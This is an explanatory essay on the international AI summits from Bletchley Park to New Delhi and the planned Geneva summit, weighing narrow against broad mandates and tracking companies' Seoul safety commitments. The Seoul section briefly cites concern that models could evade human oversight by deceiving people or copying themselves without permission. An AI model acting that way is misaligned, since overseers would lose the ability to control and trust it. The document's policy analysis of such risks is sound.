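# The dispute over the purpose of the international AI summits

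## What the summits did, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits are international meetings where governments and AI companies discuss what to do about artificial intelligence. Four have taken place, at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), and Switzerland will host a fifth in Geneva in June 2027. The first dealt mainly with the dangers of the most capable AI systems. The later ones also covered innovation, jobs, energy and access for poorer countries, and people disagree about whether the series lost its purpose or corrected it.

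A summit's *mandate* is the purpose that the participating governments accept for it, whether or not it is written down. Its *scope* is the range of subjects it covers. *Advanced AI*, or *frontier AI*, means systems that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. Each summit has produced a *declaration*, a non-binding text that governments endorse. An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The *Global South* is the diplomatic term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania.

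### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British hosts' stated aim was narrow. They wanted to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They also capped attendance at 100 people representing 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

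Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, including China, India and the United States but not Russia. New Zealand joined in October 2024. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, either through misuse or because people fail to keep them under control. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and policies in each country to match.

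As well as catastrophic risk, the Bletchley declaration covered the subjects that later came to dominate the summits. Its opening paragraphs deal with health, education, food security and the UN's development goals, and further down the governments welcomed policies that help developing countries build their own capacity in AI. But the declaration's agenda for action covered only frontier risk.

Two results of the Bletchley Park summit have lasted, both described in a minister's written statement to the UK Parliament. One was a "State of the Science" report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses. The other was the launch of the UK's AI Safety Institute, the first body of its kind. Bengio's team finished an interim report in time for the Seoul summit. The full version, the first International AI Safety Report, came out a week before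 the Paris summit, and more than a hundred people contributed to it.

On the second day a smaller group discussed safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, describes the outcome as an agreement that states would lead tests of next-generation models before deployment. China had endorsed the declaration but was not in this group.

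### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as its three interrelated goals. Leaders met online on the first day and ministers met on the second. The two sessions produced separate texts with different endorsers.

Ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration. They are the same governments that had discussed testing at Bletchley. (Singh and colleagues give the number as nine in a table, but name all ten.) Twenty-seven countries and the EU endorsed the ministers' text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, including India, which had not endorsed the leaders' declaration. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces both texts, and China is not listed as an endorser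 of either. It had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier and would endorse the Paris statement nine months later.

The leaders' declaration is short and general. In an annex, they set out an ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety, with the new safety institutes at its core. The ministers went into much more detail. They said a model's risks could be severe if it could give real help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to work with companies and researchers on *thresholds*, the levels at which such risks would count as severe unless someone reduced them. They hoped to have proposals ready before Paris, but the Paris statement contains nothing about thresholds.

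The main result of the Seoul summit was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by sixteen companies from countries including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, each company promised to assess the risks of its models at every stage of their life cycle. Each also promised to define thresholds above which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", a phrase quoted in Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*, and to explain how it would stay below them. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

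The text archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits the companies to putting all this into published safety frameworks by the Paris summit. More companies signed later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions up to 7 February 2025. The promise is weak because each company sets its own threshold, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and because the commitments are voluntary. Still, it is the only promise in the series that includes a condition under which a company would have to stop.

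### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and explained why. Its special envoy on AI, Anne Bouverot, told an interviewer that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so holds people back. After two summits, Bouverot added, the hosts also wanted to show that "you're not just meeting to meet". Neuillé (2025), in *From Safety To Action*, quotes both remarks and lists the five workstreams that France chose:

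- public interest AI
- the future of work
- innovation and culture
- trust in AI
- global AI governance

The trust workstream took over the business of Bletchley and Seoul, as one subject out of five.

Attendance grew along with the agenda. France, with India as co-chair, hosted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. CSIS observed that the size of the meeting made consensus much harder to reach but suited a host seeking investors.

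In the declaration, titled Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, governments announced a platform and incubator for public interest AI, with nine founding countries, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on AI and jobs. They praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on AI safety and "noted" the voluntary commitments from those meetings. Their only promise about a specific risk concerned the integrity of information. The text does not cover weapons or loss of control.

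Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), the French presidency's release of 11 February 2025, lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as endorsers. The English text from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has the same list. One of the Carnegie India essays gives 57 countries, though a table in the same collection gives 58, and CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs. The figure of 57 may come from a faulty list, a copy of which appears in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). That copy includes Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, which leaves 57 different countries.

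China endorsed the statement. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. The American reasons are less certain because Washington gave no formal explanation, as HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* noted. According to CSIS, US officials reportedly objected to the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against "excessive regulation", as DW (2025) reported. The two refusals were therefore not a joint protest against the broader agenda. Only the British one concerned risk, and it focused on national security, which is narrower than AI safety as Bletchley had framed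 it.

Both governments soon renamed their institutes to match. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute within days of the summit, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. Its stated goal was to move the conversation towards "demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The organisers arranged the programme under three *sutras*, or themes (people, planet and progress), and seven *chakras*, or working groups, on subjects from skills and science to energy efficiency and access to computing power. The summit was the first in the series held in the Global South, and by far the largest. Singh and colleagues put attendance at about 600,000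 people, with delegations from more than 100 countries and 22 heads of state or government.

The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact also drew the widest support of any text in the series, though the total depends on the date. When it came out on 21 February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). Three days later, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). That total included 89 countries, a figure that is also cited. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues already used 92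 in April 2026, but in places they count all 92 as countries and add the two organisations on top.

The list includes the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia, but not Nigeria or South Africa, which had endorsed the Paris statement.

Both the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, a year after the Paris summit, probably partly because it asks so little. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a document of a few pages, and the governments mostly "take note of" what the working groups produced, a phrase diplomats use to avoid committing themselves. The working groups' output includes a charter on spreading access to AI, a library of successful uses called the Global AI Impact Commons, and guidelines on retraining workers. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, explicitly rejected global governance of AI. The word "governance" does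 not occur in the declaration, which must have made it easier for the Americans to endorse. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged the week to be "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The investments announced were worth more than $200 billion.

At the Delhi summit, thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised, aggregated statistics on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to improve the testing of AI in different languages and settings, which would mean building datasets and benchmarks for "under-represented languages and cultural contexts" (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and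 good' endorsed at global summit*).

Companies that signed the Seoul pledges accepted that a finding about one of their models could oblige them not to build or release it. The Delhi commitments impose no such obligation, whatever a company's usage statistics or its models' results on tests in languages such as Tamil or Swahili. IAPS called the change a retreat from Seoul, but added that companies have kept the Seoul promises unevenly.

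"Retreat" fairly describes what the companies were asked for, but the Delhi pledges deal with other matters and did not cancel the earlier ones. Testing across languages is also a matter of safety as well as access, because a model's safeguards may work only in English. At Seoul, the ministers had already included the need for tests that allow for cultural and linguistic diversity in the safety part of their statement.

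### Counting the word "safety"

Singh and colleagues count 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi Declaration. The decline is real, but these numbers fit all uses of the words "safe" and "safety", and the phrase "AI safety" is much rarer. The following recount uses the official texts, leaving out titles and lists of endorsers.

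| Declaration | Count by Singh and colleagues | "Safe" or "safety" | The phrase "AI safety" | "Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 15 | 4 | 8 |
| Seoul (leaders), 2024 | 14 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The count for Seoul reaches 14 only if it includes "safe" in the title and "safeguards" in the body of the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The phrase "AI safety" appears more often in the Seoul text than in the longer Bletchley one, which is harder to reconcile with a steady decline. Some of those uses are names, such as "AI Safety Summit" and "Frontier AI Safety Commitments". "Frontier" is arguably the better marker because it refers to the subject that people say the summits abandoned, and it had already disappeared by Paris.

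Counts like these are decent evidence of what governments were willing to sign. The fall to zero at Delhi is hard to attribute to chance, given that one of the summit's own working groups was called "Safe and Trusted AI". The declaration also omits the word "risk".

Counts of the phrase "AI safety" in the summit declarations are poor evidence of what anyone did. Both uses in the Paris text are in a sentence thanking earlier summits. Seoul's most concrete promises are in the company commitments and the ministers' statement, which the count leaves out. At Delhi, the working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of tools for testing AI systems. The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons" that fits much the same description, so at least some of the work seems to have gone ahead under another name. But the Delhi text has no counterpart, under any name, to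 Bletchley's concern with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The nearest thing is a remark that it "remains important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects".

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland has chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the theme of the fifth summit, which will meet on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the hosts' two priorities are to seize AI's opportunities to drive prosperity and progress for all and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". They describe these priorities as complementary and say they have left the framework open enough to include new developments. The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to help shape the programme. It also plans a series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva.

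The word "safe" has returned, but it now describes the use of AI. Britain's aim in 2023 was the safe development of frontier AI, which mostly concerns a few companies and the governments that oversee them, whereas safe use concerns every country that adopts the technology.

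## Whether the mandate should be narrow or broad

A "narrow" mandate can limit which AI systems the summits discuss (only advanced AI, not all AI), which concerns they take up (only risks, not benefits too) or who takes part (a few states and companies, not everyone). Someone can want any one of these limits without the others, and the four summits combined them differently.

| Summit | Systems | Concerns | Participants |
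|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Advanced AI | Mostly risks | About 100 people from some 30 countries |
| Seoul, 2024 | Mostly advanced AI | Risks, innovation and inclusion | Ten countries and the EU among leaders, 27 and the EU among ministers, plus 16 companies |
| Paris, 2025 | All AI | Mostly benefits and social effects | Over 1,000 people from more than 100 countries |
| New Delhi, 2026 | All AI | Mostly benefits and access | Hundreds of thousands of people, with delegations from more than 100 countries |

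The summits widened unevenly. Seoul took up more concerns than Bletchley Park, but fewer governments joined its leaders' session. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two tracks in the series, a larger one that included China and a smaller one for US allies. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, calls the New Delhi summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", so attendance there is a poor guide to who shaped the declaration.

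Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) compare three possible scopes in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The narrowest covers only the safety of advanced AI, as at Bletchley Park. A wider one adds the benefits of advanced AI, for which they see a precedent in Seoul. The widest adds subjects that are not specific to advanced AI, as Paris did with work and culture. They want advanced AI to stay at the centre, though they concede that a summit only about safety may seem too focused on what can go wrong. They worry that the widest scope would bring in a much larger group of technology companies and draw the series into disputes like the one over social media.

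### Two hard cases

Multilingual safety testing fits a narrow mandate but needs people from many countries. Suppose a company tests whether its model's safeguards against helping with weapons still work in Tamil. The subject belongs at even the narrowest summit because it concerns a severe risk from advanced AI. But the company needs Tamil speakers to design and check the tests, and the speakers of many other languages live in countries that build no advanced AI.

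Cyberattacks make it harder to argue for limiting the summits to a few participants. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for under $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment by a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. A hospital in a country with no AI industry runs the same operating systems as one in California, so it can be attacked in the same way. An essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues repeats a warning that India and some other countries could get few of the benefits of AI but suffer its harms, including harm from adversaries with frontier systems.

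Those countries also have little say over such systems. When Anthropic released a successor to Mythos with added safeguards in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, citing national security. Most governments have no comparable power over the companies whose models could be used against them.

A limit on participants is therefore the hardest of the three to justify. A summit could restrict itself to advanced AI and its risks and still need most of the world to attend. Its discussion of cyberattacks would have to be limited to how advanced AI changes them, since Velasco and colleagues give cybersecurity in general as an example of the widest scope.

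### The case for a narrow mandate

Lucia Velasco, the memo's lead author, had already argued for a distinct niche for the summits before the Paris meeting. Velasco's essay *The AI Summit Series*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that the series focus mainly on advanced AI, work closely with the AI safety institutes, and include companies and civil society. The proposal is narrow in the systems it covers and fairly narrow in the concerns it addresses, but it doesn't limit participation to a small group.

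The argument for a narrow mandate starts from the observation that the G7, the G20, UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and others all compete for the same senior people, but none of them concentrates on advanced AI. That gap has narrowed since 2024. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes, and the safety institutes have their own network. But the UN's mandate is much wider than advanced AI, and a network of testing bodies can't replace a meeting of ministers and chief executives. *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) took the UN dialogue into account and still found a need for sustained work on frontier AI.

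Velasco also expected presidents and chief executives to skip a series with no clear purpose, because they cannot go to every AI meeting. Those who did come, Velasco expected, would be unable to work seriously on several subjects at once. The first prediction looks wrong so far, since the Delhi summit attracted many national leaders and the chief executives of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

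The second prediction has proved more accurate. At Delhi, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that early forms of superintelligence could be "a couple of years away", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, could arrive within five years. IAPS pointed out that the official results reflected none of this urgency. Although the people best placed to discuss advanced AI were there, governments agreed nothing about it. Scarce attention is one possible explanation, but some governments may not have wanted an agreement.

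Velasco's third reason is continuity. When the agenda keeps growing, hosts, especially those with less money, find it harder to build on each other's work, and promises pile up until nobody can keep track of them. Ministers at Seoul planned thresholds that the Paris summit then dropped, which fits this account. So does an omission noted in Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary*: the Paris statement never mentions the International AI Safety Report, which was commissioned at Bletchley Park. After Delhi, Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies and civil society groups, promised in *Building Momentum* to start tracking the commitments from all four summits. The public will not have access to its tracking platform until spring 2027.

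The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is evidence that safety work can continue under a broad mandate. It still builds on the Bletchley mandate, and it carries a foreword by India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who called safety and security "critical priorities" and tied them to inclusion in the Global South. The work survived two summits with broad agendas, probably because Yoshua Bengio's team does not depend on each new host to continue it. Continuity seems to depend at least as much on having someone to carry on the work as on limiting the number of subjects.

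Finally, Velasco argued that most of the successes of the first two summits concerned advanced AI: the Bletchley Declaration, the company commitments, the scientific report and the safety institutes. This is true, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because those summits dealt with little else. Paris also produced results. Current AI, the incubator for public interest AI, began with $400 million, according to Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit: Where Do We Go From Here?*. ROOST, a project to build open-source safety tools for companies that cannot afford to develop their own, also launched at Paris. But neither Paris nor Delhi produced another promise like the one companies made at Seoul, so the strength of Velasco's argument depends a good deal on whether the companies kept it.

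### How far companies have kept the Seoul commitments

The companies' safety frameworks were due in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a civil society group, checked the sixteen original signatories at the deadline and concluded that most had fallen short in some way, including Meta, Mistral and xAI. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says the group's tracker found that six companies had fully complied, four had partly complied and six had fallen short.

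By December 2025 there were 20 signatories, and twelve had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The twelve were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nothing for six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These six include all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also noted. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

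The latest check covers fewer companies. The Future of Life Institute looked at nine developers, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of them had signed at Seoul or later, and five of those had published frameworks:

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Safety framework, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published, mostly in effect |
| Meta | Yes | Published, mostly in effect |
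| OpenAI | Yes | Published, partly in effect |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published, partly in effect |
| xAI | Yes | Published, partly in effect |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | Not published |
| Mistral | Yes | Not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not applicable |
| DeepSeek | No | Not applicable |

Mistral and Z.ai were by then more than fifteen months late.

A company can publish a safety framework without making it thorough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion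 would have scored 54%, so the demanding standard can't explain all of the shortfall.

The worst results concern the Seoul signatories' promise to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many of their thresholds rely on words like "severe", with no measurable condition. On major decisions such as pausing development, most frameworks say only that the company "may consider" acting or will act "as appropriate".

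Since then, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger line, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

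The commitments still achieved something. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before Seoul, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes, so the summit prompted at most the other nine. But some governments have since given the frameworks legal weight. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to supply one. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say that what counts as a violation is still unclear. This is decent support for Velasco's claim that work on advanced AI was the most productive part of the series. It also shows that a narrow agenda doesn't produce firm promises by itself.

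### The case for a broad mandate

Singh and colleagues want to broaden the agenda mainly because most countries will adopt AI rather than build it. A court or a health ministry needs to know whether a tool works in local languages and how much it costs. Their collection gives the example of Adalat AI, which Indian courtrooms already use and African ones are now trying out, helped by a shared common-law history. Before the Delhi summit, the OECD similarly argued that governments have defined principles and risk frameworks and now have to put them into practice.

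But countries that adopt AI are also exposed to advanced AI's risks, as the cyberattack case shows. Their interests are a reason to add subjects, but they don't justify the Delhi declaration's omission of frontier risk. In *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*, a podcast conversation that covers whether the series lost its focus (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar argues that a global conversation about risk is impossible unless it also deals with what each country hopes to gain. Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attended all four summits and defends breadth even though he thinks people still underrate the danger of losing control of AI. His argument would be more convincing if the conversation at Delhi had produced something about risk.

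Supporters of a broad mandate also argue that it is more legitimate. Singh and colleagues warn that rules written by the countries that build frontier models may entrench the existing concentration of technology. But the Bletchley Park summit won endorsements from China and India with a narrow agenda, so a summit can include governments without broadening its agenda. A broad agenda also does not guarantee that everyone is heard. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* recommends that future hosts involve civil society groups in designing the programme and stop relegating them to "last-day slots in off-center rooms".

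The reply is that a government can attend a summit without having influence there. If it can only endorse a text about other countries' priorities, it has little say in that text. This seems right, and it is the best argument for letting more countries help set the agenda. It doesn't settle what should be on the agenda, since a country without an AI industry might well want to discuss cyberattacks.

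The third argument is that access and development matter in their own right, regardless of any link to safety. Singh and colleagues reject the idea that they are "secondary concerns to be addressed after the questions of safety". Few people would dispute the aim, but there is disagreement about whether this summit series is the place to pursue it, when so many other forums already discuss AI and development. Even the essays from Carnegie India, which helped to create the Global AI Impact Commons, raise the question of whether it will end up as one more underused international project.

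A better reason to pursue access at these summits is that the developers attend. Only they can promise to test their own models in more languages, and thirteen of them made that promise at Delhi. The same reasoning favours subjects that involve advanced AI over subjects such as retraining workers, where governments could do much of the work without OpenAI or Anthropic.

The two camps are closer on substance than the argument over names like "Safety" and "Impact" suggests. Velasco and colleagues now accept the wider public engagement and propose separate tracks so that it does not crowd out frontier work. The remaining dispute is mostly about which subject gets the ministers' time when there isn't enough for both.

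### What the Delhi endorsements show

Supporters of breadth can point to the 92 countries and organisations that endorsed the Delhi declaration. Singh and colleagues think this number validates the idea that a country in the Global South can set the terms of a major technology negotiation. Research ICT Africa, a think tank, was less sure in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026), and asked what the endorsements mean for governance led by the Global South.

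Most of the evidence suggests that the declaration required little of its endorsers. IAPS found its language largely aspirational and drawn from earlier UN resolutions. *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* welcomes its attention to access but criticises the lack of any way to track the voluntary commitments. The summit's Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is also voluntary but a little more specific. Twenty-five countries and international organisations endorsed it, little more than a quarter of the number that endorsed the declaration.

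Governments also used the same words to mean different things. "AI sovereignty" was a central theme of the summit. India used it to mean building its own technology, France to mean independence from a few powerful companies, and the United States to mean running American technology under local control.

Governments cannot have endorsed the text only because it was non-binding. The Paris statement was also non-binding and the United States still refused to sign it, so the content must have mattered too. Brookings suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation as long as it involves no new international body. The endorsements are good evidence that governments accept access and development as subjects for the summits, but very weak evidence that they wanted frontier risk removed, because nobody offered them a text that also covered it.

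### Agenda or politics

The safety results became weaker after Seoul. The broader agenda is an obvious possible cause, but US policy also changed in the same months, and Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit.

France had broadened the agenda before that. Velasco listed its five workstreams ahead of the summit, and the organisers had held regular working-group consultations and open calls for ideas, which could hardly have fitted into three weeks. A draft of the statement leaked as the summit began. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, dismissed it as vague and as making only a passing reference to the aims of Bletchley Park.

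American pressure may also have shaped the statement. RUSI cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted on a statement with no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." The published statement still covers AI's energy use, so France did not accept every condition. The omission of existential risk could have been a concession to Washington or what France wanted anyway.

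A broad agenda could also have been demanding. Anne Bouverot, the French envoy, had earlier called for a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Her plan would have been broader than Bletchley Park and much stricter. The Paris statement does not propose such a body, and the US government, which rejects global governance of AI, would not have endorsed one.

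Commercial competition has also led companies to weaken their pledges. Some now make a pause conditional on what their rivals do. They are responding to a race that the summits' agendas did not create, and they might have weakened their pledges even if the Paris summit had spent both days on frontier risk.

The Seoul summit comes closest to a useful comparison. Its hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda while the Biden administration was in office, and it produced the strongest company safety promises of the series. Adding these topics therefore did not prevent progress on safety, at least while most of the work still concerned advanced AI. Both summits that extended the agenda to all AI took place under the Trump administration, so their results cannot show how much of the decline came from the broader agenda and how much from the change of US administration.

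## Hosts, secretariat and the Oxford Martin proposal

The AI summit series has no founding treaty, no membership rules and no permanent office (a secretariat) to keep records, prepare meetings and track promises between summits. Each host government decides whom to invite and what to discuss, finds the money, and has a large say in who hosts next.

### How Geneva got the 2027 summit

Switzerland's bid is unusually well documented because many of the internal papers are now public. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) collects what the Swiss ministries for communications and foreign affairs wrote to their government in 2025. That June, they reported that no formal process existed for naming hosts, but that an informal one had developed, run by a sort of *troika* of the previous, current and next hosts. By December, they said more bluntly that India would decide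 where the 2027 summit took place because it was hosting the 2026 one.

The Swiss therefore courted India. A minister, Albert Rösti, had voiced interest at Bletchley Park and again in Paris, and officials had been in close contact with the Indian organisers since December 2024. Switzerland took a co-chair's role in the Delhi working groups. The ministries budgeted 130,000 Swiss francs for the bid, including a stand and an event at the Delhi summit. Other countries also wanted to host in 2027, and the ministries did not expect an answer until shortly before the Delhi summit. In Delhi on 19 February 2026, President Guy Parmelin announced the Geneva summit and said that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

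### What the informal system gains and loses

Velasco and colleagues think this looseness helped the first summits. A host country's leader has a reason to back a summit that the country can shape around its own priorities, and its negotiators can use the attention to get promises from others. They add that determined leaders in Britain and France may deserve more of the credit than the format. The system is also quick. Britain and South Korea opened the second summit less than seven months after the first, without negotiating a charter or budget with anyone else.

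The drawback is that the subject changes with the host. The first aim that UVEK and EDA listed for a Geneva summit was to demonstrate Swiss excellence in AI. Another was to protect Geneva's standing as a UN city, at a time when they believed UN headquarters was trying to draw digital policy towards New York. These are ordinary reasons for a government to pay for a summit, but they have little to do with continuing any work left unfinished at the previous one.

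Follow-up is also weak. The Swiss draft budget of December 2025, about 4.9 million francs before a reserve, set aside 575,000 francs for communications and visibility and 85,000 for meetings of the working groups preparing the content. It had no line for work after the summit. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) observed that the Delhi summit created no means of enforcing its declaration. Sources give different numbers for how many governments endorsed the Paris statement, and the summit series has no office that could settle the count.

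Hosting is expensive, too. According to the Swiss departments UVEK and EDA, Britain spent about 43 million Swiss francs and France €13 million before security. To keep Switzerland's costs down, the two departments proposed a meeting of ministers, not heads of government, and looked for sponsors. Under their draft offer, a company paying 250,000 francs or more would get a speaker on a panel in the official programme. The Swiss Federal Council has since said, in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), that sponsors will not influence the official agenda or the political outcomes. It puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs.

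### The Oxford Martin paper

The most detailed plan for fixing these problems is the Oxford Martin memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. Its title page is dated January 2025, but Velasco and colleagues published it on 3 February, a week before the Paris summit and too late to change the programme there. A copy that appeared on the preprint server arXiv nearly a year later seems to be an unrevised repost, since it still refers to the Paris summit as "upcoming" and has the same six recommendations.

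The paper lists thirty authors. The four main authors were Lucia Velasco, Charles Martinet, Henry de Zoete and Robert Trager. De Zoete had led Britain's work on the Bletchley Park summit and was its co-lead negotiator for Seoul. The others included Yoshua Bengio, several researchers at Chinese institutions and two employees of Google DeepMind, a company that would presumably get a seat in the proposed core group. None gave an affiliation in India, Africa or Latin America. The paper carries a disclaimer that "authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation", so it is poor evidence of what any individual author thinks.

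The Oxford Martin proposal would split the summit into two tracks rather than choose one scope for all of it, whether safety alone, safety and the benefits of advanced AI, or a wider range of topics. The core track ("Track 1") would deal with governing advanced AI, including risks that cross borders and differences between national rules. Its members would be a small group of leading AI countries, joined by the main AI companies, perhaps as observers. The wider track ("Track 2") would deal with AI in the public interest and include many more countries. The proposal recommends that governments wanting to sign a political declaration concentrate on the core track.

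The Oxford Martin proposal addresses the possible objection that a separate track for advanced AI would divide the field artificially. It argues that the most capable systems pose distinct challenges, and that countries are regulating them in different ways and need a forum to keep their rules coherent.

The Oxford Martin proposal is less clear about the wider track. Some passages limit it to the public benefits of advanced AI, while others include "broader public interest issues". Only the broader definition would let a host use the track for a session on simple transcription software for courtrooms. That definition would also make the track look a lot like the Delhi summit.

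### The five design choices

| Element | Options compared | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Fixed rotation; bidding; turns by region; joint hosting | Bidding, with turns by region where feasible |
| Secretariat | Host with a small working group; small team that stays on; independent office | Small team that stays on |
| Participants | Host's choice; fixed membership; fixed core plus guests; all countries | Two tracks |
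| Agenda | Host's choice; parallel workstreams; three hosts planning together; steering committee | Three hosts planning together, with a steering committee |
| Frequency | Annual, with online work in between; about every six months; annual, with an interim meeting | Annual, with an interim meeting |

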